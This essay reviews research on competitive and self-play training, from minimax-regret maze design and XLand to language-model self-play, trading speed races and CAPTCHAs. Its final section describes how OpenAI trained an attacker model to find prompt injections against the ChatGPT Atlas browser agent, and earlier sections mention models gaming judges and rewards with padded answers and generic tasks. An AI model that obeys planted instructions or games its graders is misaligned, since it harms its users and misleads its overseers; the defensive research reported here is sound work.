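Even perfectly measured regret can stop a learner from improving. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong choice loses 1, so the best the agent can do is guess, which scores 0 on average. An agent that knew which maze it was in would score 1. The guessing agent's regret is therefore 1 in each maze, and training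 cannot lower it.

Suppose the generator can also offer ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. An agent that has learned nothing about them has a regret of at most 0.9. The T-mazes produce more regret, so the generator keeps offering them, and the agent never practises on the mazes it could learn to solve. Its policy still satisfies the minimax regret objective, because its worst-case regret is as low as possible.

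A bank could run into the same trouble. When a fraudster persuades a customer to send money, the payment may look exactly like an honest one in the bank's data. If the bank chose its training cases by the size of the loss, it could fill the training set with such undetectable frauds and neglect those a model could learn to catch.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds. Once the generator and the learner reach an equilibrium, the algorithm fixes the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels chosen so far. It then removes those levels from the generator's options and starts a new round, in which the learner can change its behaviour only in other situations. They proved that this never raises the learner's worst regret on the remaining levels, and in tests ReMiDi kept improving where ordinary regret training stalled. They call it a proof of concept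 because a large task space has too many levels to continue until all of them have come up.

### XLand

Changing the layout of a maze doesn't change the goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind also varied the goals and the other players, using a simulated three-dimensional playground called XLand. A task in XLand combines a world (the terrain, the objects and each player's equipment), a game that gives each player a goal, and the behaviour of the other players.

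Goals are built from simple relations, such as holding an object, standing near it or seeing another player, joined by "and" and "or". For example, a player may have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. Hide-and-seek needs only the relation of seeing, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen. Some games are fully competitive, some are fully cooperative, and many are a mixture.

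During training, a generator kept changing the mix of tasks in response to the agents' performance. Stooke and colleagues looked at the whole spread of an agent's scores across tasks, so an agent couldn't make up for failing some tasks by excelling at others. Each new generation learned from the best agents of the previous one and also played against them. The researchers report that training on a fixed mix of tasks didn't work, and that adapting the mix was especially important.

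The final agent earned some reward in every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of capture the flag, a game it had never played in training. That breadth is impressive, but earning some reward is a low bar. A player earns a point for each moment its goal is met during a two-minute game, so meeting the goal briefly was enough. The agent often seemed to experiment, for instance by moving objects around until it recognised that it had met its goal.

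Further training on a new task for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes of computing, greatly improved the agent's results. Agents trained from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely. So past training helped with new tasks in the same setting. But at 900 steps per two-minute game, 100 million steps amount to about five months of continuous play.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces the successor agent, AdA, which was meant to adapt much faster. The paper adds "production rules" to XLand. These rules determine how objects change during play, and a task can hide some or all of them from the player. An agent gets several trials at a task. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory doesn't, so it can use early trials to work out the rules and later ones to exploit them. Training across a huge number of such tasks rewards learning a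 new task in a few attempts, not just knowledge of particular games.

This ability to adapt is a different kind of generality from having a large stock of answers. The hosts in Avida also became better at changing, but their changes took generations, whereas AdA adapts within a task without retraining. The novelty still levelled off after about a month, although AdA was far from running out of tasks. The tasks had probably become variations on skills it already had, or the network had reached the limit of what it could learn.

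Every XLand game runs in the same simulator, with the same physics, controls and small vocabulary for describing goals. An agent trained there can quickly learn the rules of a new game, but it never encounters a problem that can't be expressed in those terms.

### A language model on both sides

A programming language can express far more tasks than a list of wall positions or goals. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. They tested this on grid mazes with keys and locked doors, steering around obstacles in two dimensions, and driving in a simulated town.

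The procedure is a form of policy-space response oracles, with environments as one of the players. In each round, the language model writes several new versions of the current policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the latest environment. COvolve then calculates the mixture of all policies so far that has the best worst-case result across all existing environments. The language model then writes several new environments, and COvolve keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

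COvolve mixes old and new policies to prevent forgetting. Suppose an old policy always succeeds in environment A and always fails in B, while the new policy succeeds half the time in A and always in B. The new policy alone has a worst-case success rate of 50%. If COvolve uses the old policy in a third of episodes and the new one in the rest, the success rate is two thirds in both environments.

This protects old skills without combining them. COvolve picks one policy at random at the start of each episode, regardless of the environment, so it will sometimes use the wrong one. A single program that handled both environments would do better, as would a rule that picked the right specialist for each environment.

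As the environments accumulated, the latest policy on its own got worse at some of the earlier ones, and the mixture held up better. Sygkounas and colleagues show this for one representative run and give a second in an appendix, because each run creates its own environments and the results can't be averaged. They also tested the policies on standard benchmarks that hadn't been part of the contest. The table gives success rates averaged over two runs:

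| Benchmark | Latest policy only | Equal mixture of all policies | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Maze with a door and key | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Driving in an unseen town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

In the mazes, the equilibrium mixture was no better than the latest policy alone. It did better on the driving test, but with only two runs the difference could be due to chance. The equal mixture did much worse because it kept using weak early policies, so a system that keeps all its past policies also needs a way to leave out the weak ones. The benchmark mazes were easier than the evolved ones, with at most one locked door. Success there shows that the policies weren't tied to particular layouts, but it doesn't show that they could handle a harder kind of problem.

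As with POET, the gradual route mattered. When the researchers asked the language model to write a policy for the hardest environment directly, it consistently failed, even with several rounds of revision.

COvolve rewards its environment designer when the agent fails, rather than for regret, so the designer would be rewarded for making impossible levels. Sygkounas and colleagues prevented this with hand-written checks, for example that a route to the goal exists, and suggest using regret in future. They also used instructions to restrict what the language model could invent. For the obstacle game, they encouraged it to add new difficulties as long as the task stayed the same, and forbade keys, doors and coloured puzzles. Python could describe almost any task, but people chose the three kinds of task in advance and kept them fixed.

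The other limit is the language model. When Sygkounas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the older GPT-4.1, the model wrote simpler environments and weaker policies. Some of the policies' strength comes from knowledge the model already had. The maze programs, for instance, use A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes. COvolve also never retrains the model on the results, so the collection of programs grows but the model that writes them doesn't improve.

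## Does skill won in competition carry over to other tasks?

XLand's agents learned new games faster than untrained ones, but the practice and test games came from the same generator. To measure transfer, researchers need to test agents on tasks from outside the competition and compare them with agents trained on something else. If the comparison agents do just as well, competition gave no advantage over the other training.

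### Hide-and-seek

In an early test of this kind at OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with randomly placed walls, and boxes and two ramps that agents could move or lock in place. The hiders scored a point for each moment when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

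The agents began with random behaviour and went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders lock boxes together to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
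| Hiders lock every spare box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps away. Box riding depended on a quirk of the simulator that lets an agent push itself along while standing on the box it is holding. Progress depended on the arena as well as the opponents, since fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the arena less from game to game. They doubted that the game, as built, would ever produce a seventh strategy.

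They then retrained the finished agents on five new tasks with the same simulator, controls and kinds of object. Some comparison agents learned these tasks from scratch, while others had first practised alone, with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely encountered.

| Task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
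| Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents that had practised alone |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents that started from scratch, but slower to reach it |

The last result is the most surprising, since hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were entangled and therefore hard to reuse separately. A hider's way of building might, for example, depend on there being seekers to hide from. They think the gains on the first three tasks came from reusing the network's way of representing rooms and objects, not from reusing skills. Tests of agents saved at different stages fit this explanation fairly well. Memory improved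 as the contest went on, but success at moving objects was unrelated to how far the agents had progressed through the six strategies.

Baker and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only three times, so the small differences are weak evidence either way. Every task also used the hide-and-seek simulator, so the test could at most show skill at new tasks in the same setting.

### From poker to mathematics

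Language models allow a more demanding test, because they handle both poker and maths problems as text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several models on three simple zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck and tiny bets) and a negotiation in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Each model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. It gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training includes no maths problems.

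Moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence of good play than a win by the second. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a running average result for each role in each game and subtracting it from the result used in training. If the first player averages +0.3, a win (+1) counts as 0.7 and a loss (−1) as −1.3. Without the correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse".

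With the correction, scores rose on tests unrelated to games. The table shows the average percentage score over eight tests, six in mathematics and the others in graduate-level science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
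|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A second set of controls changed the opponent. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random, which is evidence against the idea that any reward would have improved reasoning. Training against a fixed language model worked at first, then levelled off once the learner had learned to exploit its opponent's habits. For example, the learner's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 0 to 62.5%.

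The self-play learner kept winning 51% to 52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it always faced a suitable challenge. But a learner that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self, so the test scores are better evidence.

Training on poker may help a model with mathematics by teaching it reasoning habits that are useful in both. When the trained model holds the weakest card and must answer a bet, it compares its options case by case. Folding loses one chip and calling loses two, so it folds. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions.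 These results fit that explanation, but splitting a problem into cases is an ordinary technique in mathematics, and counting how often the model does it doesn't show where it learned to.

### A partial replication

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base as a baseline for their own method. SPIRAL raised the model's score on the Minerva maths test from about 24% to 42.3%, close to the 42.6% that Liu and colleagues had reported. But on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, the score fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%.

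The discrepancy is less serious than it looks. Feng and colleagues' scores on the competition move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that there were 40 questions and that the five-point drop is two questions. Their training runs also took roughly 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for the original. But the result suggests that SPIRAL's gains on any single test are unreliable.

Feng and colleagues also give a good argument for why transfer might be patchy. A player can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the cases and working out the expected value of each. The first habit is useless in mathematics, but both earn the same reward for a win. They therefore had GPT-4 score how abstract the reasoning in each game was and how well it developed from turn to turn, so that a win through card-specific reasoning counted for little or nothing. With this change,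 the competition score reached 60%. If the gain holds up, winning was a poor way to select reusable reasoning, and a stronger model had to do some of the selecting.

### Was the ability there already?

The hide-and-seek agents started with random networks, whereas the language models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics, before they played any games. Competition may therefore have brought out an ability the language models already had.

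SPIRAL's own results fit this suspicion. The three base models, which had learned mainly to predict text, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The model already trained to follow instructions gained 2 points, and the one already trained to reason gained 1.4. Win rates in the games followed a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues tested models against Gemini 2.0 Flash on six games, including three that none of the models had trained on. On average, the base model won 18.7% of the time and the model trained by self-play won 59.5%. An instruction-trained model with no self-play on the games won 57.6%.

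*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with other training material more directly. The researchers had a language model invent 26 new zero-sum games. To check each one, a second model wrote its own version from the rules alone, and the researchers discarded the game if the two versions ever gave different results. Qwen3-32B then played the games against itself. Smaller models learned to imitate what it wrote, then improved through self-play.

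The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The imitation stages used the same teacher and, apart from the version without reasoning, the same amount of text:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the teacher's moves in GameSmith's games, without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
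| Imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 62.5 |
| Imitating the teacher on GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation training on SPIRAL's games added 15.1 points, about the same as imitation training on ordinary problems, and self-play then added 1.9. On the three other models that Li and colleagues tried, self-play on the same games added 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points. Removing the teacher's reasoning from the training text made the model much worse than before, so it had learned nothing useful for the tests from the moves alone.

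This is strong evidence that language models can get most of these gains without an adapting opponent. It doesn't show that competition is useless, because a model that has already learned from a good teacher has less left to gain. When Liu and colleagues compared the two methods separately, self-play beat imitation.

Training on GameSmith's games did produce a higher mathematics score than training on ordinary problems (45.7 compared with 40.6), even though 43% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues think this is because many of the new games involve arithmetic. Variety also helped. With the number of games played held fixed, the average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. But the model Mistral-Nemo learned more from ordinary problems. It started at 43.1 and scored 53.7 after training on ordinary problems, 47.9 after GameSmith's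 games and 42.7 after SPIRAL's three games.

A fraud screen trained from scratch on transactions is more like a hide-and-seek agent than like these language models, so their results give little reason to expect its skill to carry over to other tasks. A screen built on a language model might well get better at other kinds of reasoning as fraudsters try to get past it, but ordinary training might improve it just as much.

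### One role poses problems, the other solves them

Three fixed games can supply only so much variety, and even GameSmith needs templates that people wrote. Another approach has the model set its own problems. Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with short computer programs. A problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces, with one of the three missing. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the last item, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives 3, 2. The solver may have to:

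- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that produces the given output;
- write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs.

A computer checks each answer by running the code, so the method needs neither human-written problems nor a model to act as judge. It also runs each proposed problem first and rejects programs that crash or give different results between runs.

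The poser's reward has to discourage problems that are too easy as well as problems that are impossible. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, set out one version of the rule. If the solver makes eight attempts, the poser gets:

| Result | Poser's reward |
|---|---|
| All eight attempts succeed | 0 |
| Four succeed | 0.5 |
| One succeeds | 0.875 |
| None succeeds | 0 |
| The problem is faulty | −1 |

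An impossible problem gets no reward, as a walled-off maze got none in PAIRED. The reward is highest for a problem the solver can barely solve.

*Self-play SWE-RL* (2025) applies a similar division of roles to real software. One role inserts a bug into a working program, the other tries to repair it, and the program's tests check the repair. A repair always exists because the program worked before the bug was inserted, but the bug can still be too easy, or so obscure that the solver never finds the repair.

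Absolute Zero uses one model to both pose and solve problems, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that this undermines the reward for posing hard ones. In their version, the solver gets 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format. If it solves a fraction ρ of its attempts, its average reward is ρ − 0.5(1 − ρ), or 1.5ρ − 0.5. The poser gets 1 − ρ, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5ρ, which is highest when ρ = 1 and the problem is trivial. Training credits each role separately, so it doesn't directly maximize this total. But a model playing both roles loses no reward overall by posing easy problems.

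That is roughly what happened when Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves. Within 200 training steps, the solver was getting nearly everything right. The programs became shorter and simpler, and by step 100 some only multiplied a number by three. This run trained only a small set of added weights, not the whole model, so the original system may not drift as quickly.

### Separate posers and solvers

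Creus Castanyer and colleagues built PopuLoRA to prevent this drift. It has four posers and four solvers, each an adapter, or small set of extra weights, attached to a shared model that stays fixed. The system pairs posers with solvers of similar strength, using the method AlphaStar's league used to choose opponents, and rewards each poser when its paired solver fails. Every ten steps, it replaces the weakest quarter of each group with altered copies or mixtures of the strongest.

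The lead then alternated as posers found problems the solvers couldn't handle, the solvers caught up, and the posers moved on to harder ones. The solvers' success rate rose and fell throughout training, while the programs became more complex on all four measures and covered a growing range of structures. A pure cycle wouldn't produce that growth, so the contest probably escalated and broadened, at least for the 200 steps it ran. Pitting late solvers against early posers, as in a time-shift test, would test this more directly.

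The members' ratings, nearly equal at the start, also spread out, and different solvers struggled with different posers. The second finding is better evidence of specialisation, because a spread in ratings could simply mean that some members were stronger.

PopuLoRA's members had lower success rates in training than the single model but did better on external tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, they averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single model. The margins on two other coding tests were under two points. On seven maths tests, the members averaged 38.2% and the single model 34.1%, although the training used only code.

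Each adapter had the same amount of training as the single model, so the population had eight times as much in total. One poser paired with one solver beat the single model on most tests. Sixteen adapters didn't consistently beat eight, although the larger group had only half as much training when tested. Separating the two roles therefore seems to explain much of the gain, and the benefit of adding a population is less certain.

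### Tasks without an answer key

Most useful work has no program that can mark it. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, extended the scheme to tasks such as explaining, summarising, planning and writing. They started with three copies of the same model:

- The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task.
- The Judge reads the article and writes a list of marking criteria. It then scores each answer by the share of criteria it meets.
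- The Solver sees only the task and has to find what it needs by searching.

For an article about a bridge, the Challenger might ask why the engineers changed their design, and the grading criteria might include mentioning the storm that wrecked the first version. Training changes the Challenger and the Solver but not the Judge, so neither can win by corrupting the grading.

In SCOPE, the Challenger's reward for difficulty is 1 − 2|g − ½|, where g is the Solver's average score. The reward is highest when g is one half and falls to zero when every answer fails or every answer is perfect. SCOPE also discards tasks with an average score below 0.2 or above 0.8 before training the Solver. AlphaStar used a similar rule to match players with opponents near their own level.

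Kwan and colleagues still had to block two ways of cheating. Without a check that each task concerned the article and named things the Solver could look up, the Challenger wrote generic tasks unrelated to the article. Without a penalty for length, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers, because the Judge tended to give them higher marks. Competitors can exploit the biases of a model acting as judge, whereas in a game with fixed rules the final position determines the winner.

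SCOPE also provides the comparison missing from SPIRAL's main results, because Kwan and colleagues trained each model by ordinary reinforcement learning too. This used the same algorithm and the same Judge, but about 9,000 tasks that people had collected, with marking criteria from leading models. The table gives the average score on eight tests of open-ended work:

| Model | Before | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After SCOPE |
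|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

The two methods are about level. The contest's advantage was that nobody had to collect the tasks, which matters where good tasks are scarce.

SCOPE also raised scores on short factual questions, which were not among its training tasks, by 7.8 to 13.8 points, depending on the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 6.7 to 10.4 points, so again most of the transfer didn't depend on the contest. Much of what carried over was probably skill at searching, since SCOPE rewards the Solver for using its search tool and the models could also search when answering the factual questions.

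### Why the loops stall

Most of SCOPE's improvement came in its first round. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.5 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.8 in the third, while OLMo-3-7B gained 5.1, 2.1 and 0.6. With the Challenger frozen, improvement stopped after the first round, so adapting the tasks delayed the stall but didn't prevent it. SPIRAL's gains also began to level off with longer training, and Liu and colleagues concluded that longer training alone would bring diminishing returns.

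*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports the same for a different kind of self-play, in which a model learns to prefer a fixed set of good answers to answers written by its earlier versions. Over six rounds with a Qwen3 model, the average score on four general tests rose substantially at first and levelled off after the third. The paper's explanation is that the model is imitating the good answers and has nothing left to learn once its own answers match them. This applies to any contest whose standard of success stays fixed, but not directly to zero-sum games, which have no fixed set of good answers.

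Kwan and colleagues argue more generally that a solver keeps learning only while the loop gives it information it doesn't already have. A model that writes problems only from its own knowledge tends to write ones it can already solve. SCOPE avoids this by letting the Challenger and the Judge read an article that the Solver hasn't seen. In Absolute Zero, the new information comes from running the code.

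SCOPE's Judge, which stays fixed during training, is another limit. Kwan and colleagues found that the quality of the criteria it wrote limited the system more than its ability to apply them. As the Solver improves, the Judge may become unable to write criteria that describe a better answer.

Piao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher*, try to relieve both limits. Their system trains a solver model to write long research reports. Half of the training tasks come from an existing collection, and the other half come from a poser that targets weaknesses the judge has found. The judge model stays fixed, but it rewrites its criteria after comparing several of the solver's answers and adds new ones for bad habits it notices. The poser earns a reward only for criteria that at least one answer meets.

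During training, the solver's scores on the poser's tasks stayed level while its scores on a separate test of medical questions kept rising. This fits Red Queen dynamics, but every training batch also included real tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from competing with the poser.

All of these experiments used small models, mostly with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and most ran for a few hundred training steps. Larger models might stall later, or they might have less to gain because ordinary training has already brought out more of what they know.

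## Services that have faced adversaries for years

Most of the contests between programs ran for days or weeks, in settings researchers designed. Some commercial services have faced opponents for much longer, with real money at stake and nobody in control of both sides. Trading has the best records, because stock exchanges log every message they receive.

### A race in speed alone

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Its offers go stale whenever news changes the share's value. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the way exchanges process orders turns every stale offer into a race.

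Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.00 each, and news then raises their value to $100.05 each. The market maker sends a message to withdraw the offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the fastest firm wins. If the market maker and five rivals are equally fast, the market maker loses five times in six, and each loss costs it $50. It recovers the money from investors by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices.

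A trading firm that gets faster while its rivals don't takes their profits, so they all invest in speed and none of them ends up ahead. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, and by 2013 microwave links had cut it to 8.5. Light needs about 8 milliseconds for the same trip, so there was almost nothing left to gain on that route.

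Budish and colleagues measured the effect on two products that track the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved first, a trader could buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one. This one kind of trade was worth about $75 million a year. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed, which is a very pure form of Red Queen dynamics.

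### Measuring the losers

Ordinary market data do not record the firms that lose a race, because a failed order changes nothing on the exchange. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failures. It covered the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

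They counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The exchange typically takes about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to respond to a message, and a very fast trader then needs at least 29 more to react.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
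| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5–10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and an average of 79 |
| Share of the trading day that races occupy | 0.0001% |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Share of races that the top six firms win | 82% |

The same six firms also lost more than 80% of the races, since they were in nearly all of them. In about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived after the loser's, because the exchange's computers add small random delays. By 2015 the leading firms were so evenly matched that these delays sometimes decided who won.

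Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races cost investors about half a basis point, or £50 on every £1 million traded. By their measure, trading costs would be about 17% lower without the races. They estimate that the prizes total £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the counts of races because it rests on nine weeks of data from one exchange.

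### What the fastest traders leave out

The race has since moved into nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. Global Trading's *The need for speed* describes firms that have put their trading rules onto specialised chips, and some that design their own circuits to react in about ten nanoseconds. Some have also used speculative triggering, where the chip starts sending an order before it has read the whole market message that prompted it. If the rest of the message is unfavourable, the chip leaves the order incomplete and the exchange never acts on it.

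In high-speed trading, a larger system might model the market better, but a rival's simpler chip would trade before it finished calculating. According to Global Trading, neural networks can be too slow for the fastest trading decisions, so firms use them a step earlier, to search large datasets for signals or to help with less urgent decisions. A firm may therefore know a great deal about markets while its fastest trading system uses almost none of that knowledge.

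The group of fastest firms may also be close to stable. The head of one equipment vendor told Global Trading that few firms operate at around nine nanoseconds, that this group is stable, and that competition is fiercer among slower firms that trade many kinds of asset. Vendors benefit from making that larger market sound competitive, but the account fits the London figures, in which six firms already dominated.

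Cryptocurrency markets have followed a similar path. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measures the delay between the two steps of a form of arbitrage. On the exchange Binance, the most common delay fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, and in the most recent months nearly all of this trading was that fast. A message takes about 4 milliseconds to get from Binance to a server in Tokyo, so these traders too are near a physical limit. Profits per arbitrage have fallen, unlike in the S&P 500 products.

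### Changing the rules of the race

Budish and colleagues proposed ending the race with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at a single price. An order that arrives a few microseconds before another has no advantage. In the example of the fund, the firms that want to buy at $100.00 would have to outbid one another until the price approached $100.05, and the market maker would lose almost nothing.

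Other exchanges have tried smaller changes. The American exchange IEX, for example, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. But Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that slowing a market has drawbacks. With batch auctions, no one can trade between auctions, so prices take longer to reflect news. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions for years before switching to continuous trading in 2020. Afterwards, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced, while large companies' shares changed little. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

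Traders compete on speed because the rules reward it, and different rules would reward something else. No trader could have made that change alone, because the exchange and its regulators set the rules.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are short tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites use these tests, whose rules they control, to keep out automated sign-ups, spam and bulk ticket-buying. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. As programs got better at reading them, operators distorted the letters further, which made them harder for people as well.

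This escalation could last only while nearly everyone could solve the puzzles and programs couldn't, but people were finding them harder while programs were getting better at them. In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Its reCAPTCHA service had begun to rely more on picture puzzles, such as picking out the squares that contained traffic lights. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich adapted a freely available object-recognition model to these picture puzzles and solved all the ones they were set. Attackers who didn't want to build software could already pay people small sums to solve the puzzles.

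Researchers developed image recognition mainly to label photographs, guide cars and search video, not to solve CAPTCHAs, and attackers then borrowed their models. CAPTCHA designers therefore had to keep up with a whole field of research as well as the attackers they could see. A narrow service can lose a long contest this way even if it has kept pace with every opponent it has met.

The operators responded by looking at other evidence. Since 2018 Google has offered a version of reCAPTCHA that shows no puzzle. It gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 based on their behavior on the site, and the site's owner decides what to do with low scores. Such evidence includes cookies, browsing history and device characteristics. Solving a picture puzzle doesn't give an attacker a plausible history, so the attackers' skill with images became much less useful.

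The defence became broader in that it now draws on many more kinds of evidence, but its task is still to separate people from programs. It is hard to judge how much this has helped, because operators have good reason not to publish which signals they use or how often they fail.

### A browser agent and its trained attacker

Signals such as cookies are less useful to a website when a program runs inside a customer's own browser. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched in 2025, has an agent mode in which a language model reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. In an attack called prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in web pages, emails or documents, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

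OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an attacker of its own to find weaknesses before outsiders did:

1. A language model, acting as the attacker, writes a candidate injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of what the agent thought and did. The attacker revises its attempt and tries again, several times over, before it commits to a final version.
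3. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for attacks that succeed, so it gets better at finding them.
4. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. It also uses the records to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring.

The fourth step resembles AlphaStar's rule of playing most often against its hardest opponents. The attacker also has an advantage over real attackers because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

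The attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. It could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated testing had found only simple failures. OpenAI then released a retrained model to all Atlas users. It gave no success rates from before and after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also did not report how the retrained model performed against a newly trained attacker, the test that KataGo's repaired versions kept failing.

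OpenAI expects the contest to continue and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts also see the risk as built into AI browsers.

Atlas's agent mode was general from the start. OpenAI calls it one of the most general-purpose agentic features it has released, and that breadth came from training the underlying language model, not from fighting attackers. So we can't learn from Atlas whether a contest makes a narrow service general. In Atlas, where the service was already general, the contest seems to push partly toward making it narrower.

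An agent that can read any page and use any account gives attackers many ways in. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them, to check its confirmation requests carefully, and to give it specific instructions instead of broad ones. Each of these limits what the agent does or can do unsupervised. The hosts in Avida faced a similar pressure, since every extra function let in more parasites.

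The model inside the service may still be becoming more general. To resist injections it has never seen, it has to distinguish what its user wants from instructions on a web page, a skill that would be useful in almost any task. It might instead learn to recognise particular families of attack, as KataGo learned to recognise particular rings of stones. We can't tell from OpenAI's account which of these is happening.

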